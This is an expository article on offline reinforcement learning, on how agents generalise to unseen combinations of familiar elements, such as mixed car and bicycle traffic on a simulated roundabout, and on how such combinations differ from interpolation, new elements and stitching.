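# Generalising to unseen combinations of familiar elements in offline reinforcement learning

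## Offline reinforcement learning and the limits of its data

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions from a fixed record of earlier decisions, without acting in the world while it learns. An older name for it is batch reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that it is attractive where trial and error would be expensive, dangerous, slow or unethical. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medicine, where hospitals hold patients' treatment histories but no clinician would let a half-trained agent experiment on new patients.

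What the agent can learn then depends on what the record contains. A driving program may have many records of car traffic and many of bicycle traffic but none of the two together, even though it will eventually encounter both at once.

### States, actions and values on a roundabout

*State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (Duan, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated driving task, Farama's *Roundabout*, in which a car approaches a roundabout with four other vehicles on it, each a car or a bicycle. The car follows its planned route automatically, while the agent controls lane changes and speed. The agent tries to get through as fast as possible without hitting anything. By default, it makes one decision a second for eleven seconds.

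The state is the description of the scene that a decision may depend on. Here it gives each vehicle's position and speed, and whether it is a car or a bicycle. An action is a lane change or a new cruise-control target speed of 0, 8 or 16 metres per second. A transition is the step from one state to the next, which follows from the action and may involve chance. After each step the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. Farama's default settings give −1 for a collision, 0.2 for high speed and −0.05 for a lane change, before the software rescales the total. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards over the whole drive.

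The agent seeks a policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, … are the successive rewards and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A value function V(s) estimates the return from state s under a given policy. The more useful Q-function, Q(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

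Suppose the car is waiting to enter the roundabout, γ is 0.9 and only the next three seconds count. Waiting for one second and then driving fast for two earns 0 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.342. Entering at once earns 0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 0.542 if the gap is wide enough. If it is too narrow, the car crashes, the reward is −1 and the drive ends. With a 20% risk of a crash, the Q-value of entering is 0.8 × 0.542 − 0.2 ≈ 0.234, so waiting is better, but with a 10% risk it is about 0.388, so entering is better. The two options are equal at a risk of roughly 13%. The cars and bicycles in Duan and colleagues' version differ in size, top speed and acceleration, so a gap that is safe in front of a bicycle may be too risky in front of a car.

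An agent rarely knows such probabilities, and has to estimate Q from experience. Q-learning, a classic method, relies on an equation that the Q-function of the best possible policy satisfies:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ ranges over the actions available there, and E is the average over possible next states. The algorithm starts from a rough guess and repeatedly adjusts the left side towards the right side.

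### Learning without a chance to try

In online reinforcement learning, the agent acts, observes the outcome and corrects its estimates. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed dataset of transitions (s, a, r, s′) already produced by a behaviour policy, perhaps a human driver or an older program. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that copying the behaviour policy would be enough if it were already the best possible. Usually the aim is to do better than that policy, which requires acting differently. This is why Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions, such as what would have happened if the driver had acted a second sooner. An online agent could try it, but an offline agent has to infer the answer from other records, which sometimes do not determine one.

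Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, illustrate the difficulty with a two-armed slot machine. Every recorded pull is of arm 0, which pays out half the time. When they fitted a group of models to these records, the models' predictions were close together for arm 0 but varied for arm 1, where the estimated uncertainty was about ten times as large. More pulls of arm 0 would not show how often arm 1 pays out.

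Offline data may be more useful when the new situation shares parts with recorded ones. Levine and colleagues imagine a cooking robot that has made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers. They think it could likely learn to make a soup with onions and carrots from that experience alone. No experiment supports this conjecture, but the example does differ from the slot machine, where the data contain no information about arm 1, because the robot has already used both ingredients.

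### Support and density

In probability theory, the support of a distribution describes which states a dataset drawn from it can contain. The distribution gives each state a probability or, where quantities such as speed vary continuously, a probability density, which measures how common the state is. The support is the set of states for which this value is above zero, however small.

Put only two other vehicles on the roundabout and ignore everything except their kind. That leaves four states, and three imaginary towns might have them in these proportions:

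| Vehicle ahead, vehicle behind | Town A | Town B | Town C |
|---|---|---|---|
| car, car | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| car, bicycle | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| bicycle, car | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| bicycle, bicycle | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Towns A and B have the same support, all four states, but very different densities. An agent that learned in A and now drives in B has records of every kind of traffic it will meet, but in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects the proportions by counting each record of two bicycles seven times and each record of two cars one seventh of a time. Over a long sequence of decisions the weights multiply, and Levine and colleagues warn that the estimates can become very noisy. The method fails for an agent that learned in C and now drives in A, because the weight for a car ahead and a bicycle behind would be 0.1 divided by 0, which is undefined.

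When a state is missing from a small dataset, the data can't show whether it is rare or impossible. A state with probability one in a thousand is missing from about 37% of datasets of 1,000 independent records, but from fewer than one in 20,000 datasets of 10,000 records. ALVINN, a neural network, learned to steer a converted van by imitating a human driver. According to *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, a typical four-minute training run included few or no passing cars, and the van could drive erratically when one appeared. Passing cars were rare on those roads, so a longer run would have included some. In town C, however, no run would include a bicycle behind a car, however long it lasted. Duan and colleagues point out that work on distribution shift in reinforcement learning normally assumes a shared support, which is the easier case of A and B.

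### Compounding error

An agent's own mistakes can take it outside its training data, even on the road where it trained. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau describes this problem for ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van using camera images. The human driver kept to the middle of the road, so the training images never showed the view from a van that had drifted to one side. A small steering error would produce such a view and make the network's next command less reliable. The van might then drift further, and the next image would resemble the training images even less, a process known as compounding error. Pomerleau addressed this by shifting and rotating each camera image in software to create 14 more, as if the van were elsewhere on the road, and calculating the corrective steering direction for each.

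Suppose a policy that imitates an expert errs with probability ε per decision on states like those in the data, and the drive has H decisions. At each decision, the policy has a chance of about ε of leaving the data. After that, the error rate ε no longer applies, and in the worst case every later decision is wrong, up to H of them. The expected number of mistakes can therefore be of order H²ε. If an expert could label the right action in the states that the agent itself reaches, the bound would fall to order Hε. Levine and colleagues present both bounds. With ε = 0.01 and the eleven decisions of the roundabout, the bounds are about 1.2 mistakes and 0.11. With 100 decisions they are 100 and 1, and a bound of 100 no longer excludes a drive in which every decision is wrong.

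Later work shows that quadratic growth can be avoided in some settings, but that growth can be even faster in others. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed imitators that learn with the logarithmic loss, a penalty that grows as the policy gives the expert's action a lower probability. For a deterministic expert who follows one rule throughout, they proved that the loss of reward grows only linearly with H when every step carries its own reward. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that for continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the error of a smooth and deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with H. This holds even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves, and it applies to offline reinforcement learning too. The two results are compatible because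 guarantees like those of Foster and colleagues require the learner to match the expert's actions in a strict sense, which Simchowitz and colleagues show is impossible when actions are continuous. They also found that the exponential growth can be avoided with expert data that spread widely enough around the usual path, or with more complex policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time.

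All of these bounds start from an error rate on states in the data. That error rate does not cover a drive that begins in traffic outside the data's support, where the agent faces unseen states before it has made any mistake.

### Conservatism, behaviour cloning and world models

Value-based methods estimate a Q-function and choose the action with the highest estimate. On a fixed dataset, some untried actions have estimates that are too high by accident. The maximum in the Q-learning equation selects those actions, and the error passes into the value of the state before. An online agent would try the overrated action and correct the estimate, but an offline agent cannot. The usual remedy is conservatism, also called pessimism. The algorithm either keeps its estimates low for actions that the data do not contain, as conservative Q-learning does with a penalty during training, or holds the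 policy close to the behaviour policy. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, describe the goal as a Q-function that never exceeds the true one, for any state in the data and any action. However, conservatism can keep an agent from trying better actions. In the slot machine example, the agent of Ni and colleagues always pulled arm 0 when the penalty on uncertainty was heavy enough, even where arm 1 paid more. An agent that they trained without the penalty, on the whole range of plausible machines, tried arm 1 briefly and then kept to the better arm, losing slightly where arm 1 was worse.

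Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the recorded action from the state, as ALVINN did. It doesn't estimate the values of actions, so it cannot overestimate those of untried ones. It also ignores reward, so it copies bad driving as faithfully as good driving unless someone first selects the successful drives. Despite its simplicity, it remains a serious competitor to offline reinforcement learning. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) cite results in which imitation with additional expert data often beat offline reinforcement learning.

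A world model is a learned predictor of the next state, given the current state and an action. By repeatedly feeding the model's prediction back in with a new action, an agent can build an artificial trajectory, called a rollout, from which to plan or learn. But the data constrain the model only on the state-action pairs they contain, and many models that agree on those pairs disagree elsewhere. Errors also compound, because each prediction is the input to the next. Designers therefore tend to keep rollouts short and add conservatism. Ni and colleagues instead used long rollouts, often of 64 to 512 steps, and stopped them when the predictions of a group of models differed too much. They reasoned that a long rollout relies less on the Q-estimate at its end, the part most prone to overestimation. With γ = 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 0.53 after 64 steps and 0.006 after 512. On 33 datasets,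 the method was competitive with the leading conservative methods, and it set new best results on seven.

Much of this effort addresses untried actions, but there is evidence that unfamiliar states now matter more. Park and colleagues trained agents offline on six simulated tasks, let them continue learning online, and measured how far their actions were from those of expert policies. In many of the tasks, the agents' accuracy stayed flat on states from the dataset and improved only on states they reached themselves. Accuracy on the states they reached was also the best predictor of performance. Park and colleagues advise practitioners to collect data that cover many states, even if this means including poorer actions.

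The advice assumes that data collection can reach the states in question, which is impossible on the roundabout used by Duan and colleagues. During training, the simulator produces either all cars or all bicycles, with equal probability. It mixes them only in the test. If each of the four vehicles counts separately, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible arrangements, and training includes two of them. A more adventurous agent would record new speeds, new gaps and some near misses, but never a bicycle among cars, because its driving doesn't affect which other vehicles are on the road. Researchers call the other 14 arrangements out-of-combination states, or unseen combinations. The agent must act in these states without any data on them from its training environment, although it has dealt with both kinds of vehicle many times.

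## What counts as an unseen combination of known elements

We can call 14 of the 16 roundabout arrangements unseen combinations only after deciding what the parts of a scene are and when two scenes contain the same parts. Duan and colleagues set out these decisions in a formal definition. The definition suits their roundabout well, but it can give the wrong result elsewhere without an added condition.

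### From elements to states

The definition starts with a set E of base elements, which Duan and colleagues describe as the "most elementary and identifiable" parts that matter for the task. In traffic, E might be {car, bicycle}. In a maze, where the agent's location matters, E is the set of all points (x, y) in the plane. A state with n elements has a latent vector z = (z₁, …, zₙ), where each zᵢ is a member of E. Elements can repeat, so (car, car, bicycle, car) is a valid latent vector for four vehicles. The set of all latent vectors is Z = Eⁿ.

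A list of vehicle kinds does not determine a scene. Each element therefore also has attributes, r₁ to rₙ, such as a vehicle's colour, position and velocity. A rendering function f turns the elements and attributes into a state:

s = f(z, (r₁, …, rₙ))

This approach comes from research on images. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that draws two small shapes on separate canvases, each from its own list of properties, and then lays one canvas over the other.

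Whether a combination is unseen depends only on the latent vector z. Four cars on a roundabout have z = (car, car, car, car) wherever they are, so a new pattern of gaps between them is not an unseen combination.

### The combinatorial support constraint

Let P be the distribution of latent vectors in training and Q their distribution in the test, with probabilities (or densities) p(z) and q(z). Duan and colleagues impose three conditions:

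- The two supports differ: supp P ≠ supp Q.
- Training does not cover every latent vector: supp P is smaller than Z.
- Every element that occurs in the test also occurred in training. They call this the combinatorial support constraint.

As a formula, the constraint is

⋃ᵢ {zᵢ ∈ E : q(zᵢ) > 0} ⊆ ⋃ᵢ {zᵢ ∈ E : p(zᵢ) > 0}

Here p(zᵢ) is the probability that slot i holds a given element, whatever the other slots hold. The right side pools the elements from all slots in training into one set, and the left side does the same for the test. If a tram appeared in the test, the constraint would fail, because no slot held a tram in training.

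### Sixteen arrangements on the roundabout

*Toward Fast and Generalizable Decision-Making with Diffusion Models* (Duan, 2025), a master's thesis that includes the same study, specifies that the latent vectors have five slots. The first is for the agent's own vehicle, which is always a car, and the other four are for surrounding vehicles. The test uses two cars and two bicycles for the surrounding traffic, in any order.

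| Bicycles among the four vehicles | Arrangements | Probability in training | In the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | no |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | no |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | no |

The test thus covers six of the 14 unseen arrangements. If order doesn't matter, there are only five combinations, one for each row of the table. Training contains two of them, and the test uses one of the remaining three.

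All three conditions hold, since the supports do not overlap, training covers only part of Z, and both elements occurred in training. Each of the four traffic slots holds a car half the time and a bicycle half the time, as it would if all 16 arrangements were equally common. Someone who checked the slots one at a time would therefore not notice that 14 arrangements were missing.

The training traffic never mixes cars and bicycles, so the only car the data record behind a bicycle is the agent's own. The number of unseen arrangements grows quickly with the number of vehicles. With k kinds and n vehicles there are kⁿ arrangements, and only k of them contain a single kind, so ten vehicles of two kinds would leave 1,022 of 1,024 arrangements unseen.

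### Different supports without a new combination

All three conditions can hold even when the agent has seen the test arrangement in training. For example, an agent could train on every arrangement except four bicycles and then be tested only on four cars. The training and test supports differ, training does not cover all of Z, and every element is known.

One of Duan and colleagues' tests may be of this type. It uses SMACv2, a benchmark based on the strategy game StarCraft II, in which agents each control one army unit and fight together against the computer. In the scenario they call simple, the agents train on random mixtures of three unit types, drawn with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and then play in teams of a single type. If the game draws each unit independently, about 18% of three-unit teams and 4% of five-unit teams in training already have a single type. In that case, the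 test changes only how common these teams are, like the move from town A to town B, which have the same kinds of traffic in different proportions.

The remedy is to apply the definition to single latent vectors. A vector z in the test is an unseen combination if p(z) = 0 and each of its elements occurred in training. Researchers can then report the share of the test made up of such vectors. On the roundabout, the share is 100%. In the simple StarCraft scenario, which trains on random teams and tests on single-type ones, it is zero if the draws are independent. Duan and colleagues' hard scenario trains on single-type teams and tests on random ones. They describe its training and test supports as non-overlapping, but with independent draws at the same rates, about 18% of random three-unit teams would be single-type, so the share would be about 82%.

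### Known elements in unfamiliar slots

The combinatorial support constraint pools elements from all slots, so an element that occurred only in slot 1 also counts as known in slot 2. Suppose slot 1 is the vehicle ahead and slot 2 is the vehicle behind. The training set is {(car, bicycle)} and the test state is (bicycle, car). Both sides of the formula equal {car, bicycle}, so the constraint holds. The test state is also outside the training support, so it counts as an unseen combination of known elements, even though the agent has never had a bicycle ahead of it or a car behind it.

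This classification is hard to defend. If the slots are interchangeable, (bicycle, car) is the same combination as (car, bicycle), and nothing is unseen. If the slots have different roles, a bicycle ahead is itself a new element, just as a tram would be. The state appears to be a new combination of known elements only because order counts when the definition compares supports but not when it collects elements.

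The slot for the agent's own car makes the problem worse. If the agent trains only on bicycle traffic, the latent vector is (car, bicycle, bicycle, bicycle, bicycle). The element "car" has then occurred in training, so a test in mixed traffic would satisfy the constraint even though the agent has never met another car.

A better rule pools elements only across slots with the same role. On the roundabout, the four surrounding vehicles form one group and the agent's car forms another. Every element that appears in a group during testing must also have appeared in that group during training. The training set of Duan and colleagues meets this requirement, but training on bicycles alone does not. If every slot has its own role, the rule becomes a slot-by-slot comparison like that of Wiedemer and colleagues.

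Whether slots have the same role depends partly on how the agent reads the scene. Duan's thesis assumes that the order of the vehicles doesn't matter, but their order in the simulator's default observation carries information. According to Farama's *Source code for highway_env.road.road*, the program sorts the other vehicles by their distance along the lane from the agent. An ordinary neural network treats a bicycle in the nearest vehicle's row as a different input from one in the farthest vehicle's row.

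Designers can remove this dependence. Leurent and Mercat (2019), in *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic*, require that a driving policy π satisfy

π(· | s₀, s₁, …, s_N) = π(· | s₀, s_τ(1), …, s_τ(N))

for every reordering τ of the N other vehicles, while the agent's own state s₀ keeps its place. With 14 other vehicles there are about 87 billion orders, far too many to learn from examples, so they built the requirement into the network. They compared three networks of similar size at a simulated crossroads. A standard network that read the vehicles as an ordered list crashed often and did worst, while an attention network that ignores the order did best. Order is not the whole explanation, however, because a third network, which read the scene as a grid and was also unaffected by the order, was so cautious that it did only slightly better than the first.

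A bicycle ahead still differs from a bicycle behind when we ignore the order of the list, because each vehicle's position is one of its attributes and stays with it when the list is reordered.

### The choice of elements

Duan and colleagues note that one can describe the same environment using different elements, depending on how much detail the task needs. This choice alone can determine whether a state is an unseen combination.

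If each whole scene is one element, the latent vector has a single slot, and any scene that did not occur in training is a new element, so no scene can be an unseen combination. At the other extreme, the elements could be the grey levels of pixels. Farama's *Observations* describes an option that shows the agent greyscale images of 128 by 64 pixels. With 256 grey levels, such an image has 8,192 slots, which allow about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ latent vectors, whereas Duan and colleagues collected 3.84 million states (320,000 drives of 12 steps). Almost every new image would therefore be an unseen combination, including one of four cars a pixel away from their recorded positions. An image of random noise would also be one, provided that every grey level had occurred somewhere in training.

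The rendering function does not narrow the choice of elements. Wiedemer and colleagues point out that any function has a trivial compositional form, in which the components stay unchanged and the final step computes the whole function. Being able to write a state in terms of certain elements is therefore no evidence that they are its natural parts.

The requirement that elements matter for the decision is more useful, especially if it is made stricter, so that two things count as different elements only if swapping one for the other, all else equal, can change the best action. Red and blue cars would then be the same element, but cars and bicycles would be different ones, because in Duan and colleagues' version cars are longer (5 metres against 2) and can accelerate faster (6 m/s² against 2 m/s²). The rule also excludes the coarse choice E = {vehicle}, under which all 16 arrangements would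 have the same latent vector and mixed traffic would look familiar.

Even so, single vehicles may not be the right elements. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) models data as the product of many small causal mechanisms, each with its own inputs. A model can generate a new combination if the inputs that each mechanism needs have already occurred together in some training example. For example, a model that has learned from a chicken eating rice could produce a peacock eating rice. On the roundabout, single vehicles would be enough if each moved independently of the others. But Farama's default traffic follows a driver model that, according to Leurent and Mercat, accounts for other vehicles in the same lane. One mechanism then takes a pair of vehicles as input, and the training traffic never includes a car following a bicycle. If such pairs are the elements, the mixed roundabout contains new elements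 and no longer meets the constraint.

No single rule for choosing the elements suits every purpose. Researchers can at least define the elements before running the test, so that nobody can explain away a failure by redefining them afterwards.

### Speed and other attributes

Duan and colleagues reserve the latent vector for what matters to the decision and use the attributes to fill in the rest of the scene. Colour belongs among those attributes, but velocity, their other example, does not, because it affects both the reward and the safety of a gap. They set cars to 23–25 m/s and bicycles to 4 m/s, so from 24 metres away a car arrives in about a second and a bicycle in six. In Leurent and Mercat's experiment, the trained agent paid most attention to vehicles whose position, heading and velocity made a collision likely. In one scene, the agent had stopped for an approaching vehicle and accelerated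 as soon as the vehicle's heading showed that it was turning off.

The definition is defensible here because the kind of vehicle is a good guide to its speed, as the two speed ranges do not overlap. But Duan and colleagues chose these speeds for each kind, and a car stuck behind a bicycle has to slow down. The definition also ignores speeds that are new for a kind of vehicle. Four cars at 40 m/s have the latent vector (car, car, car, car), which occurred in training, so they do not count as an unseen combination even if no recorded car ever drove that fast.

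One solution is to make speed part of the element. Two kinds of vehicle and three speed bands give six elements and 6⁴ = 1,296 arrangements. Duan and colleagues do something similar in their maze experiment, where the latent vector consists of three waypoints on the agent's path, each with a position and a velocity. For the roundabout, it may be better to keep the two kinds and require that each vehicle's kind, speed and position have occurred together in training. Any failure would then be due to the mixture of vehicles rather than to a car at an unfamiliar speed.

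### Vehicles out of sight

*Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) raises another objection, that the definition rules out a varying number of objects. Duan's thesis partly answers this with a third element, null, which stands for a vehicle the agent cannot see. Scenes with fewer than four visible vehicles then still fill all four slots, but a fifth vehicle would have no slot.

With null as an element, however, the training and test supports on the roundabout can overlap whenever the agent sees at most one kind of vehicle. The thesis wrongly states that they overlap only when the agent sees no other vehicle at all. If both bicycles in a test scene are out of sight, for example, the agent sees two cars and two nulls, as it would in car traffic with two cars out of sight. If any of the vehicles can be out of sight, the agent may see zero, one or two cars and zero, one or two bicycles.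 Five of these nine combinations include at most one kind of vehicle, and each of the five can also occur in training. Such cases are likely because the Farama simulator leaves out vehicles well behind the agent by default.

A drive can therefore switch between familiar and unseen combinations as vehicles come into view. The same happens in StarCraft when a unit dies. Duan and colleagues point out that once a mixed pair loses one unit, the survivor is in a situation it knows from training. They distinguish the true latent vector from the empirical one, which comes from what the agent observes. Since the agent acts on its observations, it makes sense to apply the definition to the empirical vector at every step and report the share of steps that contain unseen combinations.

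### Positions and other continuous elements

In a maze, the elements are points in the plane. If only recorded points counted as known, nearly every test position would be a new element, because it would almost never match a recorded point exactly. Counting every point in the support of the underlying distribution as known can be too broad. A normal distribution, for example, gives every point a positive density, so no point would count as new.

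Suppose the speeds of two neighbouring vehicles, each measured in standard deviations from its average, are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.95. A speed of +2 or −2 has a density of about 0.054, so neither is unusual for a single vehicle. The pair (2, 2) has a density of about 0.066, but the pair (2, −2), where one vehicle is much faster than average and its neighbour much slower, has a density of about 10⁻³⁵. The pair (2, −2) is inside the support, so it does not count as unseen, even though no real dataset would contain anything close to it.

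In practice, the definition needs two thresholds, one for single elements and one for combinations. A state is an unseen combination if each element's density is above the first threshold and the whole latent vector's density is below the second. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.0001, the pair (2, −2) is an unseen combination and (2, 2) is familiar. The pair (6, 6) is neither, because each speed on its own is too rare to count as known.

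Tests on continuous tasks rely on such a judgement, even when it is unstated. *AnyGoal* (2026) uses a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. In the expert recordings, the agent's movements depend closely on the block's position. In one variant, the agent must instead reach a corner without touching the block. The paper describes the agent and action factors in this variant as familiar, which for continuous quantities means close enough to the recorded ones.

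Results can depend on how similar two combinations must be to count as the same. If a square maze is divided into 100 cells and a path is described by the cells of three waypoints, there are 100³, or a million, possible triples, and a million recorded paths could in principle cover them all. Halving the side of each cell gives 400 cells and 64 million triples, of which the same recordings can cover at most 1.6%. A path that was familiar on the coarse grid may be an unseen combination on the fine one, so a result on unseen combinations is more convincing if it holds at several cell sizes or similarity thresholds.

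## How unseen combinations differ from interpolation, new elements and stitching

Traffic can be unfamiliar to an agent without containing a new combination of vehicles, and a method that helps with one kind of unfamiliarity may not help with another. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four relations between training and test data. The table applies them to the three imaginary towns, with only two other vehicles on the roundabout. p_train(x) and p_test(x) are the probabilities (or densities) of a state x in the training and test data.

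| Relation | Condition | On the roundabout |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | p_test = p_train | The agent trains and drives in town A |
| Different density, bounded ratio | p_test(x) ≤ κ · p_train(x) for every x and some fixed number κ | It trains in A and drives in B |
| Out of support | Some set of states has positive probability in the test and zero in training | A tram appears |
| Out of combination | x = (x₁, x₂), where x₁ and x₂ each occur in training but p_train(x) = 0 | It trains in C and meets a car ahead and a bicycle behind |

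### From bounded ratios to missing support

If the training and test distributions are the same, the only obstacle is a shortage of records. If the density ratio is bounded by κ, no kind of traffic is more than κ times as common in the test as in training, and the average test error is at most κ times the average training error. Scenes with two bicycles are seven times as common in town B as in town A, so κ is 7. Suppose an agent chooses the wrong action in 1% of scenes in A, always in scenes with two bicycles. It is then wrong in 10% of the two-bicycle scenes, and in B it will be wrong 7% of the time, which equals the bound.

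Even when the training and test distributions have the same support, the ratio of test to training density can be unbounded. Suppose the gap between two vehicles, measured in standard deviations, follows a normal distribution with mean 0 in training and mean 1 in the test. Every gap is possible in both, but the density ratio at a gap of x is e^(x − 1/2). This is about 12 at x = 3 and 90 at x = 5, and it grows without limit, so no κ can bound it. Netanyahu and colleagues treat missing support as the most extreme case of an unbounded ratio. For example, a tram has probability zero in training, so no multiple of that probability can reach its probability in the test.

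They introduce the out-of-combination setting as a special case of out-of-support. Each part of a test state must lie within that part's training support, but the whole state need not lie within the training support. Taken literally, this also covers a test in which nothing is new, so readers have to infer from the words "special case" that the whole state must lie outside the training support. Comparing each part only with its own training values does avoid a problem with Duan and colleagues' definition, because a bicycle that appeared only behind the agent in training does not count as a known element ahead of it.

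The formula has two parts but the full roundabout has four vehicles, so the classification depends on how one divides the vehicles into parts. If each vehicle is a part, all six arrangements in the test are out of combination. If the parts are instead the first two vehicles and the last two, each part was either two cars or two bicycles in training. Only two of the test arrangements, two cars followed by two bicycles and the reverse, are then out of combination. The other four contain a mixed pair, which neither part held in training, so they fall under new elements, along with the tram.

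Rewriting a state can also turn a new element into an unseen combination of familiar ones. Surrounding cars in training never exceed 25 m/s, so a car at 44 m/s is outside the support. Netanyahu and colleagues would rewrite its speed as 24 + 20, where 24 is an anchor, meaning a familiar value, and 20 is a difference. Both occurred in training, the difference between a car at 24 and a bicycle at 4, but not in this combination. The rewriting adds no information, and it helps only if the effect of a difference carries over from one anchor to another.

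Researchers disagree somewhat about whether unseen combinations are easier than new elements. Duan and colleagues consider them easier, because an agent tested on arbitrary new elements has no relevant data to learn from. Netanyahu and colleagues warn that without further assumptions an unseen combination may be just as hard. Both points seem right. Records of cars and of bicycles are relevant to mixed traffic in a way that they are not to trams. But an agent can use them to determine how to act in mixed traffic only if something is known about how the vehicles' effects combine, such as the low-rank structure for which Netanyahu and colleagues prove an error bound.

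### Two meanings of interpolation

Researchers often describe a test on cases similar to the training data as interpolation and a test on other cases as extrapolation. Some count a test state as interpolation if it lies within the support of the training distribution. Others use a geometric definition, in which a point is an interpolation if it lies inside or on the boundary of the convex hull of the data. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the data points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) adopts the geometric definition in order to criticise it.

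The two meanings differ even for a single number. A speed of 14 m/s, between those of the bicycles and the cars, is inside the hull of the recorded speeds but outside their support. If the fastest recorded car drove at 24.8 m/s, a speed of 24.9 m/s is outside the hull but still within the support.

The geometric definition is much less useful when each data point contains many numbers. Balestriero and colleagues argue, from theory and experiments, that in datasets with more than about 100 dimensions a new point almost never falls inside the hull. A rough calculation makes this plausible. If a dataset has 1,000 records of 8,192 independent continuous measurements, the same number as the pixels in the simulator's greyscale image, a new record from the same distribution has less than one chance in ten million of staying within the recorded range of every measurement. The hull lies within those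 ranges, so the chance of falling inside it is smaller still. Real pixels are not independent, so the figure for images would differ. Even so, a test can be an extrapolation in this sense when the training and test distributions are identical, and Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the definition is a poor guide to how well a model will generalise.

The answer also depends on how the state is written down. Code each of the four vehicles as 0 for a car and 1 for a bicycle, and the 16 arrangements become the corners of a four-dimensional cube. No corner of a cube is a weighted average of other corners, so every unseen arrangement is an extrapolation. Now ignore the order and simply count the bicycles. Training contains 0 and 4, the test contains 2, and 2 is the exact midpoint. The same test has become an interpolation, although nothing on the road has changed. (In this description it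 is no longer an unseen combination either, because 2 is a new value of the only factor.)

### Inside or outside the hull

For ordered quantities such as speed, the hull does have a clear meaning, but it has no bearing on whether a state is an unseen combination. Let a state be a pair of speed bands, for the vehicle ahead and the vehicle behind, where 0 is slow, 1 medium, 2 fast and 3 very fast. All four cases are possible:

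| The test state is | Inside the hull | Outside the hull |
|---|---|---|
| an unseen combination | (1, 1), after training on the other eight pairs of bands 0 to 2 | (1, 1), after training on (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| a state with a new value | (1, 1), after training on (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2) | (3, 0), after training on all nine pairs of bands 0 to 2 |

The eight pairs form a 3-by-3 grid with its centre, (1, 1), missing. Medium speed occurred both ahead and behind, so only the combination is new. The centre is inside the convex hull of the eight pairs because it is the average of (0, 1) and (2, 1). After training on only (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the pair (1, 1) still combines known values, but it is outside the hull. The coordinates of any weighted average of those three points add up to at most 1, and those of (1, 1) add up to 2.

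At the centre of the grid, a learner has data on every side, so it may only need to assume that the best action changes gradually with speed. Beyond the hull, that assumption is little help in predicting how the best action will change, and the learner needs an assumption about how the two speeds act together.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses one term, "combinatorial interpolation", for two different ideas. Zero-shot means that the agent gets no further training before the test. The survey describes tests by their context, a setting that stays fixed for a whole episode, such as the kinds of vehicle on one drive. When the factors of the context are linked during training, the survey distinguishes combinatorial interpolation from ordinary interpolation and extrapolation. The main text defines combinatorial interpolation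 by the convex hull of the training contexts, but a figure caption defines it by factors that take familiar values in unseen combinations.

Combinatorial interpolation is defined differently from interpolation within the convex hull of the training contexts, as the survey's own example shows. An agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity is fixed at 1, or with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction is fixed at 1. The hull of these contexts is a triangle in which friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5. Kirk and colleagues give (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) as examples of combinatorial interpolation, but their sums are 1 and 1.4, so both lie outside the triangle. The context (0.8, 0.8) lies inside it and satisfies both definitions. Half the area of unseen combinations lies inside the hull and half outside, so researchers who report "combinatorial interpolation" on such a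 task should say which half they tested.

For categories without an order, like car and bicycle, Kirk and colleagues take the hull to be just the values that occurred in training, which removes the conflict. They also propose a rough order of difficulty. Interpolation along an ordered factor is probably easiest, followed by unseen combinations of known categories, such as mixed traffic, then extrapolation along an ordered factor, and finally new categories, such as the tram. They base this expectation partly on earlier work and do not test it in the survey.

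How the factors vary in training also matters. Kirk and colleagues expect their friction and gravity example to be hard because the two never vary together. In the roundabout example, by contrast, the four vehicles vary only together, all cars or all bicycles, so the effect of swapping a single vehicle never appears in the data.

### Joining in time and combining in one moment

Stitching, which joins pieces of different training trajectories, also produces something new from familiar parts. Duan and colleagues use a drawing to distinguish it from their own problem. The training drives include trees to avoid and pedestrians to wait for, but never both at once. An agent that goes round a tree and later waits for a pedestrian can follow a different recorded drive for each part, but no recorded drive shows how to do both at the same time.

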